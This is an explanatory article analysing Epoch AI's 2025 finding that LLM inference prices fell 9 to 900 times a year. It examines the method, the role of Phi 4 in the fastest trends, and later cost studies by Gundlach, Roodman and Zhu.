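# Epoch AI's 2025 finding that LLM inference prices fell rapidly but unequally

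## What did Epoch AI measure, and how?

The price of using a large language model of any given ability fell steeply between 2021 and early 2025. In March 2025, Ben Cottier, Ben Snodin, David Owen and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in artificial intelligence, estimated the rate of decline in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. They found that prices were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level of performance required. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of hard science questions fell by a factor of about 40 a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) lists the analysis among the group's ten most viewed short pieces of the year.

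### Tokens, list prices and a fixed level of performance

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An average English word is one or two tokens. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Companies sell inference through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. They charge by the token and list prices per million tokens, usually with one price for input (what the customer sends) and a higher one for output (what the model writes). OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to the DeepLearning.AI news item *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*.

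List prices alone do not show whether AI has become cheaper, because the product keeps changing. Appenzeller (2024) pointed out in *Welcome to LLMflation*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that OpenAI's leading model in November 2024, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its public launch in 2021. The price of OpenAI's best model had therefore not fallen, even though the price of getting what GPT-3 could do had fallen enormously. Both Appenzeller and Epoch set out to measure how the price of a fixed level of capability falls.

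Appenzeller looked up the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test for language models. In November 2021 GPT-3 was the only one, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, reached the same score for $0.06. The price had fallen 1,000-fold in three years, or 10× per year, a trend he called "LLMflation". He had less history for a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4 in March 2023, but the price at that level fell about 62-fold over the next twenty months, or roughly 12× per year.

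Appenzeller's estimate came from one benchmark, two performance levels and the models of three developers, and he compared the curve with a 10× line instead of fitting one to the data. Four months later, Epoch studied much the same question using more benchmarks and performance levels, and fitted a line for each. Most of what was new in its results came from that change, because it produced a range too wide for a single number like Appenzeller's to describe well.

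### The six benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard test that gives each model a score. Epoch used six of them:

- MMLU covers general knowledge. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, on which experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.
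- MATH level 5 is the hardest of five grades in a collection of 12,500 competition problems that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, put together.
- MATH-500 is a mixed sample of 500 problems from the same collection, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, kept out of their training data so as to test on them.
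- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 hand-written programming problems; a solution counts if it passes a handful of automatic checks.
- Chatbot Arena has no answer key. Visitors to a website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, and Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, convert the votes into a rating for each model.

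Most of the scores came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and tracks their prices. Epoch ran MATH level 5 itself, and ran GPQA Diamond when Artificial Analysis had no result. It filled the remaining gaps with scores from Papers with Code, a website that gathered published results, or from the models' developers.

All of these were respectable tests for language models in 2023 and 2024, but some have since become very easy. By October 2026, the best GPQA Diamond score listed by Artificial Analysis was 96.3%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The study therefore tracks the price of abilities that were impressive when its models came out but are ordinary now.

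### Which price counts

Artificial Analysis also supplied most of the prices. Nine of the study's 36 unique observations came from Epoch AI's own records. They cover GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 models, for which Artificial Analysis had no public figures. Each observation is a model at a particular price. When a seller changed the price of an existing model, Epoch added an observation with the new price and the date of the change, so GPT-3 appears at $60 in November 2021 and at $20 in September 2022. Price cuts on old models can therefore affect the trend, just as new models can.

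Separate prices for input and output make it hard to say which of two models is cheaper. Epoch followed Artificial Analysis in blending them into a weighted average, with three parts input to one part output. For GPT-4, the blended price is (3 × $30 + $60) / 4 = $37.50, while Appenzeller's unweighted average would be $45. The 3:1 weights suit customers who send three tokens for every token they receive, such as someone who has documents summarized, but suit other customers less well. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* now uses weights of 7:2:1 for cached input (text the provider has already processed), fresh input and output, so blended prices on the firm's website today are not directly comparable with those in Epoch's table.

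If a model's developer ran its own API, Epoch used the developer's price. Any provider can sell access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters. When the developer of such a model had no API, as with Meta's Llama series, Epoch took the median price across providers. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that prices for the same open-weight model often differ tenfold or more between providers. It found Llama 3.1 70B on sale for as little as $0.20 per million tokens, while Epoch's table lists it at $0.72. The "lowest price" in Epoch's study is therefore the lowest typical price, and a customer who shopped around could sometimes pay less.

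If a price depended on how much text the model had to take in at once, Epoch used the one for the shortest limit.

Epoch excluded all reasoning models, including o1. These models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for every token of it, so a reasoning model can cost more to run on a benchmark than an ordinary model with a higher price per token. A fairer measure for them is evaluation cost, which is the number of tokens used on the benchmark times the price per token. Excluding them makes the remaining models' prices easier to compare, but it also omits the models that were then setting records in mathematics and science.

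### From prices to a yearly rate

Epoch chose which levels of performance to follow based on each benchmark's record scores. Whenever a new model beat every earlier model on a benchmark, its score became a performance threshold that later models had to reach or exceed. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch published trends for the thresholds of 33% (GPT-4), 50% (GPT-4 Turbo), 53% (GPT-4o) and 56% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

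For each threshold, Epoch then went through the models in order of release and kept a model only if it met the threshold at a lower price than every earlier model that had met it. For example, Anthropic released three Claude 3 models on March 4, 2024, at blended prices of $0.50, $6 and $30. All three matched GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch kept only the $0.50 model, Claude 3 Haiku, in the series for that score. GPT-4o met the same threshold in May 2024 at $7.50, but Epoch left it out because a $0.13 model was already available. GPT-4o's own score set a higher threshold, and the series for that threshold starts with GPT-4o.

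A series like this can only go down, because it doesn't record price increases or the withdrawal of cheap models from the market. It also doesn't record how far a later, cheaper model exceeds the threshold, so a model that scores 53% counts the same as one that barely passes with 33%.

Epoch kept a series only if it had at least four models in it. To each it fitted a straight line by regression, using the natural logarithm of the price:

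ln(price) = a + b·t

Here t is the release date in years, a is the height of the line at the start, and b is its slope, which is negative when prices fall. Each year adds b to the logarithm of the price, which multiplies the price by e^b. This is the same as dividing the price by e^(−b), which is the rate of decline. A slope of −2.3 means prices fall by a factor of about 10 per year, and a slope of −3.7 means a factor of about 40.

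Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of prices assumes that they fall by a constant proportion each year. A straight line through the dollar prices would have them fall by a constant amount each year, so they would eventually drop below zero. Epoch compared the two and found that the logarithmic version had a much lower Bayesian Information Criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models, where lower is better.

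### GPT-4's score on the science questions

The 40× figure is based on a series of six models, starting with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Epoch had no GPQA Diamond result for that version, so it used the June 2023 version's score of 33%, because the two had performed similarly on many other benchmarks. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Cheapest-so-far model | Date | Score | Blended price | Price on the fitted line |
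|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 14, 2023 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | November 6, 2023 | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | February 26, 2024 | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | March 4, 2024 | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | May 10, 2024 | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 (Microsoft) | December 13, 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

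(Anyone who looks up the original will find the last column under the heading "Predicted log price". The figures in it are ordinary dollars.)

Phi 4 was released 1.75 years after GPT-4. Over that time the fitted line drops from $53.03 to $0.08, so its slope is (ln 0.08 − ln 53.03) / 1.75, or about −3.7. This means the fitted price falls by a factor of about 40 each year.

A quicker way to get a yearly rate is to use only the first and last prices. The price fell from $37.50 to $0.12, a factor of about 312. At a constant rate over 1.75 years, that is about 27× per year. Both calculations use the same data, but one result is about 1.5 times the other.

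The gap comes from the four models in the middle. Prices fell by a factor of 2.5 in the first eight months, then by a factor of 115 in the six months from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 1.5 Flash, and then hardly at all until Phi 4. They fell twelvefold in a single week in early 2024, between Mistral Large and Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large were three to four times more expensive than the fitted straight line, which raises its earlier part, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash were well below the line and lower its later part. This makes the line steeper, so it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

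Both numbers are valid. A customer who paid for GPT-4 at the beginning and Phi 4 at the end saw prices fall at an average of 27× per year. The 40× figure is the rate of steady decline that best fits all six prices, so it doesn't depend entirely on two of them. With so few prices, the choice of method alone changes the result by about half, so a published rate of 40× is best read as "tens of times per year".

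### The headline numbers

Epoch's table contains 21 series of this kind across the six benchmarks, each with four to nine models. Prices fell by between 9× and 900× per year, with a median of 50×. A price halves about every four months at 9× per year, about every nine weeks at 50×, and a little over every five weeks at 900×.

In the table's fitted prices, the slowest decline is for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU. The price of matching that score fell from $2.59 to $0.08 in nineteen months, or 9× per year. The median of the 21 series is for GPT-4 Turbo's score on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell from $34.11 to $0.49 in thirteen months. That is between 46× and 47× per year, which Epoch AI evidently rounded to 50×. The 900× figure is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell from $11.09 to $0.21 in seven months, based on four models. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines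 all came from the most recent year of data and might not last.

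## Why do the rates range from 9 to 900 times a year?

Epoch AI wrote in the title of its study that prices had fallen unequally "across tasks", but its 21 series also differ in the level of performance that models had to match and in the months they cover. The table below sorts the series by benchmark and by the model whose score set the level. The rates are recalculated from Epoch's published fitted prices and rounded. A dash means there was no series for that pair.

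| Level to match | MMLU | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | MATH level 5 | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12× | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 16× | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9× | 9× | – | 18× | – | 10× |
| GPT-4 | 16× | 37× | 40× | – | 73× | 76× |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 36× | – | 47× | 175× | 160× | 245× |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 870× | 700× | 700× | 180× |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | – | 250× | – | – | – |

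The middle half of these rates lies between 16× and 180× per year. Only three are much above 250×.

### Task, level and period

The rows show how the rate depends on the task. The price of matching GPT-4's performance fell by 16× per year on MMLU and by 76× on Chatbot Arena. The difference comes from how soon a small, cheap model could match GPT-4 on each test. Gemini 1.5 Flash, at $0.13 per million tokens, beat GPT-4's Chatbot Arena rating in May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4 came out. No model in the data priced below $2 matched GPT-4's 86% on MMLU until February 2025, when Gemini 2.0 Flash did so at $0.18.

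The performance level affects the rate more than the benchmark does. In the GPQA Diamond column, the rate goes from 40× a year for GPT-4's score to 870× for GPT-4o's, which is about twenty times as fast. The MATH-500 rates differ by a factor of almost forty. Within a row, the fastest rate is at most about seven times the slowest, so "across tasks" describes only the smaller part of the spread.

The effect of performance level is hard to separate from the effect of date, because a price series can't begin until some model reaches its level. On GPQA Diamond, the series for GPT-4's and GPT-4o's scores both end with Phi 4, but GPT-4's starts fourteen months earlier. The price of GPT-4's level fell 312-fold in 21 months, while the price of GPT-4o's level fell 62-fold in seven months, a higher yearly rate. That higher rate could mean that prices fall faster for better models, or that all prices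 fell faster in 2024.

Epoch AI's fastest trends were all recent, so it tested whether the rates depended on the period. After selecting the models that had set a new low price, it removed those from before January 2024 and fitted the trend lines again. The median rate of decline rose from 50× to 200× per year. Rates rose overall even at performance levels that models had reached before 2024, so Epoch suggested that price drops had recently accelerated across performance levels and benchmarks.

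Repeating this exercise with the listed prices gives mixed results. For GPT-4 Turbo's level on GPQA Diamond, the cut removes only GPT-4 Turbo itself, and the rate jumps from 47× to about 900×. But the rate falls from 40× to about 25× for GPT-4's level on the same benchmark, and from 12× to between 3× and 4× for GPT-3's level on MMLU. A model at GPT-3's level already cost $0.20 by the end of 2023, and no model in the data costs less than $0.07, so the price had little room to fall. The acceleration in 2024 came mostly from GPT-4 Turbo's and GPT-4o's levels, whose prices fell from several dollars to between ten and twenty cents.

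Later work supports the idea that the level matters in its own right. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied prices between April 2024 and November 2025, so the slower market of 2023 could not affect their comparison. They sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and followed the cheapest models in each band. The cost of running the benchmark fell by 31× per year in the top band and by 1.7× in the bottom one. Their overall rates for different tasks were much closer together: 5.3× on GPQA Diamond, 11.7× on a set of competition mathematics problems and 4.7× on a test of fixing software, all with wide margins of error. (The top band still starts later than the bottom one, since nobody had a model that good in April 2024, so the two effects are not completely separate even here.)

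There is also some independent evidence that 2024 was unusual. In an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues plotted the lowest price for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that the trends did not look like straight lines around May 2024. If so, a single yearly rate averages slower and faster periods, and a series that covers only the fast period will show a very high rate.

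### The 900× trend

The four models behind this trend, for GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond, are:

- GPT-4o, at $7.50 in May 2024
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $6.00 in June
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19 in September
- Phi 4, at $0.12 in December

The rate of 900-fold a year is extrapolated from seven months of data, in which the observed price fell about 62-fold. The fitted line falls 53-fold over those 214 days. If it continued at the same slope for a full year, the fall would be 53^(365/214), or about 870-fold, which Epoch AI rounded to 900. By May 2025, the line would reach a little over one cent per million tokens, but the cheapest model at any performance level in Epoch's data cost seven cents.

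Most of the slope comes from Phi 4. Across the first three models, the price fell by a factor of 3.4 in four months, and a line through those three gives about 30× per year. With Phi 4, the price fell by a further factor of 18 in less than three months. A standard 90% confidence interval for the slope, based on all four prices, runs from about 6× to more than 100,000× per year. With only four points, and a line that misses the third by more than a factor of two, the data show little more than that the price fell quickly.

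The price of GPT-4o-level performance fell steeply with or without Phi 4, but the rate is near 900× per year only with Phi 4 included. Without it, the trend as listed would have three models, one fewer than Epoch required, and would drop out of the results. However, other cheap models arrived soon after Phi 4. Selecting the cheapest-so-far models again without Phi 4 adds DeepSeek-V3 ($0.48, late December 2024) and Gemini 2.0 Flash ($0.18, February 2025). The series then has five models, and the price falls by about 150× per year.

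Phi 4 scored 53%, exactly the threshold to qualify, on a test where Epoch put the standard error of its own scores at around 3 percentage points. If it had scored one point lower, the published range would have ended at about 700×. It missed the next level up on GPQA Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 56%, where the rate is 250×. The price of a 53% model probably doesn't fall more than three times as fast as the price of a 56% model.

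The rate also depends on the date of the $0.12 price, which Epoch gave as December 13, 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources its Phi-4 small language model* (2025) reports that the model was at first available only through Microsoft's Azure service, and that Microsoft released it for download on January 8, 2025. Other companies could not have sold access to it before then. It is unclear whether $0.12 was Microsoft's price in December or the usual price among other providers later. If it was the later price, moving the date to January lowers the rate of decline from about 870× to about 510× a year. DeepSeek-V3 also joins the series, as the cheapest qualifying model for the two weeks before Phi-4, and including it lowers the rate to about 280×.

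Phi 4 could replace GPT-4o for some tasks but not others. Microsoft built Phi 4 with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained it largely on synthetic text meant to teach reasoning. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) compares the two models on a range of tests. Phi 4 scored higher on graduate-level science questions (56.1 against 50.6) and competition mathematics (80.4 against 74.6). It scored far lower on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (3.0 against 39.4), and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions (63.0 against 84.8). Someone with many physics problems to solve could have switched from GPT-4o to Phi 4 and cut their bill by 98%, but customers of a general assistant would have noticed the change.

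This one model strongly influences the study because it is the last point in nine of the 21 series, including the three fastest. The two 700× rates in the table, for GPT-4o's level on the two mathematics benchmarks, come from the same four models at the same prices, so they are one trend that appears twice. Finally, the highest of 21 noisy estimates is more likely to be too high than too low, which is a reason to distrust the top of the range regardless of how Epoch calculated it.

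### The 9× trend

At the other end, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval fell by about 9× per year, nearly the same rate as on MMLU. The series covers six models over 18 months, starting with GPT-3.5 Turbo at $3.25 in June 2023, falling through $0.75, $0.50, $0.26 and $0.13, and ending, again, with Phi 4 at $0.12. The largest single drop is a factor of 4.3. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 5× to 18×, and removing Phi 4 only changes the rate from 9× to 13×. The slow end of Epoch's range is therefore much better established than the fast end.

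The price fell 27-fold in the slowest series and 62-fold in the fastest, which tracks GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond. The total falls therefore differ by a factor of a little over two, while the yearly rates differ by a factor of almost a hundred. Most of that gap arises because the series cover different lengths of time. If the 62-fold fall had taken 18 months instead of seven, its yearly rate would have been about 16×.

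The high rate still reflects a real benefit, since customers are better off getting a 62-fold price cut in seven months than waiting a year and a half for it. But turning seven months of data into a yearly rate assumes that prices would keep falling at the same pace for five more months that nobody had observed, an assumption the 9× rate doesn't need.

### Which errors push the rates up?

Epoch AI listed several weaknesses of its method. Some would make prices appear to fall faster than they did, and others could make the fall appear either faster or slower.

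Epoch examined token use more closely than the other factors. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but writes twice as many tokens, its answers are only five times cheaper. Models do seem to be writing more, since Epoch AI reported in a 2025 newsletter that responses to benchmark questions are getting longer. This biases the measured rates of price decline upward.

Epoch used its own benchmark runs, which record the number of tokens, to compare the fall in evaluation cost with the fall in price per token for six trends. The two fell at similar rates. The largest gap was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where evaluation cost fell by 200× per year and price per token by 400×. (The fitted prices in the main table give about 250× for the same level, perhaps because this comparison used a different set of models, limited to those with recorded token counts.) Even that gap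 is small in terms of halving times, which were 48 days for evaluation cost and 42 days for price per token. Epoch's reply is therefore convincing for ordinary models.

Epoch left out reasoning models, so its rates may not apply to them. Gundlach and colleagues included them, measured the cost of whole benchmark runs, and found much lower rates of price decline than Epoch did. They attribute the difference to token use, a later study period and a sample with nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, but did not work out how much each contributed.

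Overfitting is harder to dismiss. A developer may train a model on benchmark questions by accident, or use knowledge of a benchmark to decide what to train on, and either can raise the score without making the model better at anything else. Epoch thought the practice had become more common since 2024. If so, it biases the rates upward in the period when they are highest, because a cheap new model can match an older model's score without matching its ability. Epoch did not test how large this effect was.

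Phi 4 probably had not memorized the answers to its mathematics benchmarks. Abdin and colleagues removed test questions from its training data, then tried the model on American high-school mathematics competitions from November 2024, which took place after they had finished collecting that data. It beat much larger models there as well. Its weak results on facts and instructions suggest instead that a model can be genuinely good at the kinds of tasks benchmarks measure and mediocre at much else.

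Epoch also acknowledged that benchmarks leave out many abilities that make a model useful, as well as practical features such as how fast it produces text. When the cheap replacement is a small model tuned for reasoning, this omission again makes the price fall look faster than it was. But the method can also make the fall look slower, because it gives a model no credit for scoring well above the threshold. The last model in the series for GPT-3's level on MMLU scores 75%, against GPT-3's 43.9%, so a customer who bought it got a much better product as well as a lower price.

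Random error in the scores mostly adds noise to the rates. Epoch and Artificial Analysis had both run GPQA Diamond in 33 cases, and their results differed by 2.9 percentage points on average. Neither was consistently higher, since the average signed difference was only 0.1 points. Still, errors of this size can decide whether a cheap model gets into a series. If a cheap model's score is too high by chance, the model enters too early and the price fall looks steeper. But a threshold is by definition a record score, and records also tend to be too high by chance, which raises the threshold and keeps cheap models out. There's no obvious reason to expect either effect to be larger, but in a series of four models either can change the rate several-fold.

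Missing models could also raise or lower a rate, depending on whether the gap is early or late in the series. Epoch argued that gaps were unlikely to matter much, because the cheapest model at a given level tends to be well known. DeepSeek-V3 scored 57% on GPQA Diamond, but it doesn't appear in any of Epoch's MMLU series, not even the one for GPT-3's level, so the dataset evidently had no MMLU score for it. If it matched GPT-4's 86% on MMLU at its own price of $0.48, adding it to the series for GPT-4's level would leave the rate at about 16× per year. The 900× trend comes from a shorter series, and removing one model changes it by a factor of six.

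## Did the fall continue, and what caused it?

The price of a fixed level of performance kept falling after March 2025, but not at 900× a year. In Epoch's fastest trend, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond was $0.21 per million tokens in December 2024. If that trend had continued, the price would have fallen to about $0.0002 by December 2025 and dropped another fivefold by March 2026. The lowest input price for a model of any quality in Du's March 2026 dataset was $0.01, about forty times the projected December price.

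The price per token had little room left to fall. Phi 4, the last model in the trend, already cost $0.12, so switching to the cheapest tokens in Du's dataset would have saved a further factor of 12 at most. Getting the same answers for less than that required using fewer tokens, which could save a lot because reasoning models used so many.

Token use also varies too much between reasoning models for list prices to be a good guide to cost. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight leading reasoning models in pairs on twelve tasks. In 32% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more to run, so it must have used roughly seven times as many tokens. Even when the same model answered the same question repeatedly, it could use up to 9.7 times as many thinking tokens on one run as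 on another.

### Three later measurements

Three later studies measured the fall again in different ways. Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, Roodman and Emberson tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu built a price index for the whole market, much as a statistical agency might for computers.

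| Study | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Tokens from the cheapest adequate model | 2021 to early 2025 | 9× to 900×, median 50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run, at a constant score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 10× |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13× |
| Zhu | Tokens at constant capability, across the models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× (40%) |

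Gundlach and colleagues took the lowest input and output prices for each model from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' pages. They multiplied these by the number of tokens that Epoch AI had recorded when it ran the model on a benchmark. For GPQA Diamond, this gave them 138 prices for 93 models. Then they fitted an equation to the costs:

ln(cost) = a + c·ln(s / (1 − s)) + b·t

Here s is the score as a fraction and t is time in years. The term with s accounts for the higher cost of better models, so b is the yearly change in cost at a constant score. That term also stretches the scale near the top, where points are harder to gain, so going from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%.

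For their main result, Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. They estimated that the cost fell at a rate of 5.3× on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4× to 11.5×) and 11.7× on competition mathematics (about 5× to 26×). The software test had only 13 prices, and its interval is so wide that the cost may not have fallen at all. With every model included, the three rates drop to 3.8×, 7.0× and 1.6×. The researchers think this is because many developers were prioritizing something else, such as speed.

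They give several reasons for finding lower rates than Epoch. Counting tokens surely matters for reasoning models, though it changed the rate by a factor of two at most in Epoch's own check on ordinary models. The later study period is a less convincing reason. They suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast when the technology was very new, but Epoch's fastest falls came in 2024, and their data also covers most of that year. The period can explain the gap only if prices fell much more slowly in 2025. Using more models probably matters a good deal, since a single model like Phi 4 can set the rate in a series of four models.

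Another difference, which they don't list, is that their main rates average over all levels of performance, while Epoch fitted each level separately. Their rate for the top band of GPQA Diamond scores, 31× per year, is not so far from Epoch's median of 50×.

Roodman came closest to repeating Epoch's original study, but priced answers instead of tokens. For each score, he looked for the cheapest way to reach it across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. His five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize the result as a fall of 47% per quarter in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. At that rate, an answer that costs $1 today would cost 53 cents in three months and 8 cents in a year, which matches the 13× annual fall in the table. The annual rate was 7× to 10× on game puzzles and 16×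 to 19× on mathematics, a far narrower range than Epoch found in 2025.

Roodman and Bye also found that the fall slows as a level of performance gets older. The cost of reaching a new level drops 75× per year at first, but only 4.7× per year two years later. This explains a good part of Epoch's original range, because the 900× series covers only the first seven months of a new level, while the slow series run for a year and a half or more. It doesn't explain the whole range, since even the initial rate of 75× is far below 900×.

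Costs sometimes fell faster or slower than the average. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). Roodman and Bye say the 13× trend goes back five years, but the detailed data start in 2023 and they describe the earlier evidence as coarser. They also caution against treating the numbers as exact, because benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

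The price in their best-known example fell much faster than the average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 per question. Just under eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop. At 13× a year, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in that time, so the example is a poor guide to the typical decline.

It also seems to name the wrong model. Roodman and Bye give the starting point as o3, released on January 31, 2025, but Epoch AI's list of leading models dates o3 to April 16. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on January 31, so they probably meant that one. The start date affects the rate, since a 725-fold fall over eighteen months is about 80× per year, but counted from o3's release it would be closer to 200×.

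Another estimate from the summer of 2026 shows a faster fall than Roodman's average. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August, used Artificial Analysis' measurements of cost per task to estimate that the price of a given level of capability had fallen to about a thirtieth of what it was a year earlier. It also argued that the decline was speeding up.

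### The cheapest model and the whole market

Zhu got a much lower number, and his paper answers a different question. He gathered 21,024 list prices for text and code models and estimated a single capability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. He then fitted this equation:

ln(price) = a + β·θ + δ

In it, θ is the model's capability, β is how steeply prices rise with capability, and δ is a separate number for each month. If δ goes down from one month to the next, a model of the same capability has become cheaper. Economists call the result a hedonic index, a kind of quality-adjusted price index. From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms. Since e^(−0.51) is about 0.6, this is a fall of about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%).

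The average list price rose by about 7% a year over those months. The index fell only because the models on sale got better, and it fell in steps as new ones arrived. Half of the total drop came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall.

The 40% depends on how Zhu handled errors in the capability scores, and on whether he used six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. His alternatives run from 29% to 59% a year. (An earlier version of the paper had a faster main rate, equivalent to 52% a year. Zhu replaced it after finding that the index's fall in the final month came from a change of data source.)

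An index like this falls more slowly than the price of the cheapest adequate model because it counts every listing equally, including old models whose prices haven't changed. Suppose ten equally capable models each cost $10, and a new one, just as good, arrives at 10 cents. The cheapest price falls 100-fold, and a customer who is free to switch can get all of that saving. But if the ten old models stay on sale at $10, the average of the logarithms of the prices drops by ln(100)/11, or 0.42, so the index falls by only 34%.

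That isn't the whole explanation, though, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models. Among those above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by 37% a year. Above the 75th percentile it fell by 57%, or 2.3× per year, still nowhere near 13×. The dates don't explain the gap very well either. Zhu cites a quality-adjusted index from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, that fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. That is 2.4× per year, over nearly the same months in which Epoch's median rate was 50×. (The OECD's index covers other kinds of AI as well as text.)

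Much of the remaining gap probably comes from tokens per task and from the levels of performance chosen. Zhu's main index tracks the price per token, so it misses the saving when a new model reaches the same answer with less text. Roodman's levels also include scores that only expensive reasoning models could reach at the start of 2025, when a median model was already fairly cheap. Prices fall fastest for newly reached levels.

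The rate of decline also depends on which models people use. Zhu had 2025 usage figures for 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Their quality-adjusted price fell by about 7× per year when he counted every model equally, and by about 22× per year when he weighted the models by the tokens customers bought. The sample is small and covers one marketplace, but it suggests that counting all listings equally can understate what customers gained.

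Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but could not establish that it had fallen. One version of his index rose, another fell, and every interval allowed for no change. As Zhu says, this doesn't count against Roodman's 13×. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and applied it to all the earlier months. If a company had made a model more concise after its release, the data would not show it. His task data also lack most of the models behind the 13×. They include only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some score in Roodman's data between April 2025 and July 2026.

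### Better models, cheaper chips or thinner margins?

In its 2025 study, Epoch AI named smaller models and cheaper hardware as likely causes of the fall. It found no clear evidence that sellers' profit margins were shrinking, but it did not model any of these causes. The main cause matters because competition can lower prices only to the cost of providing the service, unless companies are willing to lose money, while technical progress can keep lowering that cost.

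Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes by looking at open-weight models. They argue that competition stops providers from charging much more for these models than the computing costs. If so, open-weight prices should follow that cost, and any faster fall in closed-model prices would be evidence about competition.

At a constant score, the cost of running the best-value open-weight models fell by 4.6× per year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7× on competition mathematics. Hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor is a little over 3× on both benchmarks, with 90% intervals from about 1.5× to between 7× and 8×. Gundlach and colleagues attribute it to algorithmic progress, in which they include new designs, better training data, and training small models on the output of large ones.

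How much of the price decline is left for competition to explain depends heavily on the benchmark. Dividing the rate of decline for all models by the rate for open-weight models gives a factor of only 1.2 on GPQA Diamond, but 2.5 on competition mathematics, where it is not much smaller than the algorithmic part. The researchers also suspect that competition caused a sudden drop in the price of closed models scoring between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, which open-weight models did not match. Epoch's 900× trend tracks the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53%, which is in this range, although the series ended with an open-weight model.

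The assumption that open-weight models sell near cost is reasonable but may be wrong. MIRI found tenfold price gaps between providers of the same model, which are hard to reconcile with all of them selling near cost. Gundlach and colleagues removed free offers and used the lowest remaining price, which should be the closest to cost but could still be below it. And if margins on open-weight models shrank between 2024 and 2025, some of the 3× reflects competition.

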